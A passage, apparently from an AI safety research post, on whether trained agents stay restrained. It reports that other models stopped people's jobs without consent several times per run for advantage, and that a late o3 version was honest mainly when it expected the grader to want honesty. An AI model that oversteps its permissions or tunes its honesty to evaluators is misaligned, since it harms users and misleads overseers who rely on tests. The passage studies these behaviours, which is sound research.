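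Good behaviour is still useful evidence against the claim that conflict is inevitable. Opus 5 never stopped another person's job without consent, in a setting where other models did so several times per run and doing so tended to be advantageous. Training can therefore produce a capable agent that passes up an advantage, at least at this level of ability and in this kind of task. It is not yet clear whether such restraint lasts as training continues. The early version of o3 was honest in a way that depended only a little on what it thought the grader wanted, while the late version's honesty depended on this almost entirely. Repeating that measurement on each new model, with and without safety training, would show whether models are becoming more reliably restrained or just better at passing tests.
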